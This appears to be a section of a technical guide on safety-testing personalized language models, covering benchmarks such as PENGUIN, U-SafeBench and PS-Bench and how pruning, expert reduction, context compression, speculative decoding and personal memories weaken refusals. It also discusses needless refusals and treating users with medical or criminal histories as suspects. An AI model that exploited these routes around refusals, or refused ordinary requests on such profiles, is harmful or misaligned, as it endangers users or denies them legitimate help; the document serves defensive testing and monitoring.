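PENGUIN's scoring favours answers written with knowledge of the user's background. GPT-4o was given that background when rating every answer, and a third of the score is for tailoring the answer to it, which a model can't do without knowing it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight models that process images. Without the user's background, they scored about 1 to 1.5 for personalization but 2 to 2.5 for judging the seriousness of a risk. Knowing the user probably does help, but a combined score makes it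 hard to tell how much of the gain is in safety. GPT-4o's ratings in PENGUIN did agree well with human ratings on 350 cases, with a correlation of 0.92.

The Reddit users were also unusually open about themselves. Wu and colleagues kept only profiles with at least seven of the ten facts, and 0.4% passed. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds only one, three or five facts to each prompt. An operator should test with the amount of user information the system will normally have.

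*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other benchmark, U-SafeBench, which tests refusal. It pairs 1,507 requests with user profiles that make them dangerous, such as a request to order beer with the profile of a pregnant user. In another 429 cases, it pairs such a request with a profile that makes it harmless. The model always receives the profile. Its safety score is the share of dangerous requests it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share of harmless ones it carries out.

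The first version of *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* tested 18 models, which refused an average of 18.6% of the dangerous requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%. The two Mixtral MoE models refused about 10%, but the dense Mistral-7B refused only 5.6%, so there is no sign that the experts caused the low refusal rates. The published version covers the 20 models that Luo and colleagues mention.

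The overall score is the harmonic mean of the safety and helpfulness scores, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. GPT-4o scored 31.9% for safety and 80.0% for helpfulness, so its overall score is 2 · 31.9 · 80.0/(31.9 + 80.0), or 45.6%.

Low refusal rates in U-SafeBench don't contradict the gains in PENGUIN, because a careful answer that warns a depressed user about a drug and suggests help could score 5 in PENGUIN and still count as a failure in U-SafeBench. Refusal may also be the wrong response. U-SafeBench counts it as unsafe to tell someone with an arson conviction how to light a fire quickly, although that person might be going camping. The benchmark's profiles consist of medical conditions and criminal records, so a model trained to do well on it could learn to treat people with either as suspects.

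Personal context can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that harmless memories can make a harmful request look legitimate. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, sends harmful requests to agents with personal memories and adds harmless conversations about a continuing theme in the user's life. For example, months of talk about a chemistry course might make a dangerous question look like homework.

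An operator should test harmful requests with and without the user's profile. Requests that are dangerous only for some users should be tested with the profile of a user they could harm and with that of a user they wouldn't. For example, asking for beer with a pregnant user's profile and again with another adult's shows whether the model uses the information or just refuses more often. If the information is in an adapter instead of the prompt, the operator should run the test with the adapter attached and again with it removed. PENGUIN and U-SafeBench put the facts in the prompt, so their results don't show whether a model would use them equally well if it had learned them through training.

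### Testing combined changes

A personalized model may be fine-tuned and pruned, then run on a server with fewer experts. The combination can fail even if each change passes its own test, because a model may still refuse harmful requests after one or two changes that slightly weaken its refusals, but not after a third.

Luo and colleagues note that researchers mostly study personalization methods separately. Some studies combine two changes. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), for example, removed whole layers from small language models and then retrained them. Removing layers lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%.

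The effect of retraining depended on the data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples reproduced this behaviour. A training plan without those examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Testing only for needless refusals would have favoured the model trained without safety examples.

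Potraghloo and colleagues found that running a 4-bit version of Qwen2-57B-A14B with five experts instead of eight raised its harmful compliance by 4.2 points when it was instructed not to refuse. Both configurations were 4-bit, so the result doesn't include any effect of quantization. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) pruned an 8-bit Mistral-7B to improve its safety. Before pruning, that model gave unsafe answers 20.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the unquantized version.

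None of these studies tested a model that was fine-tuned, pruned and then served with fewer experts, and none used one person's data. The operator has to test the finished combination. To find out whether two changes make each other worse, one can compute

interaction = r₁₂ − r₁ − r₂ + r₀

where r₀ is the original's harmful compliance rate, r₁ and r₂ are the rates after each change alone, and r₁₂ is the rate after both. If these are 2%, 5%, 6% and 20%, the interaction is 11 points. Simple addition would have predicted a rate of 9%.

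Three changes, each applied or not, give eight possible versions of the model, including the original. For each user, it is enough to compare the finished model with the original and test the other versions only if the finished model fails.

### Changes that require a new test

Some changes require a new test even though they don't alter the model's weights. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) studied systems that compress a long prompt into a shorter set of vectors, which might appeal to an operator with long user profiles. With one of these systems, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 96.2% to 36.5%, while it still refused almost no safe prompts. Potraghloo and colleagues also cite studies in which compressing the key-value cache removed refusals. Other researchers found the same for a form of speculative decoding in which a small model drafts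 tokens and the large model checks them too loosely.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Base model, adapter or training settings | The whole test |
| Pruning method, share pruned or calibration data | The whole test |
| Number of experts, or the rule for choosing them | The whole test, including long conversations |
| Quantization, cache compression or speculative decoding | Harmful and harmless requests, and ordinary tasks |
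| System message, profile, memory or context compression | Harmful requests with and without the profile, and requests that are dangerous only for some users |
| Server software or hardware | Runs of the original, then a short paired test |
| Judge or scoring rule | New labels for the stored answers of both models |

Safety results at one setting don't predict those at the next. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* found that safety changed sharply between 30% and 50% pruning, so an operator who has tested a model at 30% can't assume it is safe at 40%.

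If an adapter learns continuously, testers should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. Suppose harmful compliance rises by half a point every night. Each version would stay within a three-point limit on the increase from the previous night, but after seven nights the total increase would be 3.5 points.

### What to monitor and when to return to the base model

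Between full tests, the operator can send a small fixed set of harmful and harmless requests to a rotating selection of adapters. The refusal rate in real conversations is harder to interpret, because it also changes when people ask different things. Most users send few harmful requests, so their conversations reveal little about their own adapters. Incoherent text, complaints about needless refusals and sudden changes in answer length are still worth investigating. The operator can do most of this monitoring with counts, without creating another store of private text.

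The operator should decide before release what will trigger a return to the base model. If an adapted model gives even one detailed answer to a very dangerous request that the base model reliably refuses, the operator should withdraw the adapter at once. A significant rise in failures on a routine test is less urgent, and a second test on new requests can confirm it. If several unrelated adapters start failing at the same time, the cause is probably something they share, such as a software update, and withdrawing them one by one won't help.

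To withdraw a version, the operator has to detach the adapter, restore the previous number of experts and other settings, and delete cached results that the withdrawn version computed. If the operator also has to undo pruning, the server needs enough memory to run the unpruned model.

When an operator removes a user's adapter, it may need to keep the user's profile. If the user has told the system about a history of self-harm, removing that information too could make the answers more dangerous. The operator should therefore test the base model with the profile in its prompt before needing that model as a replacement.
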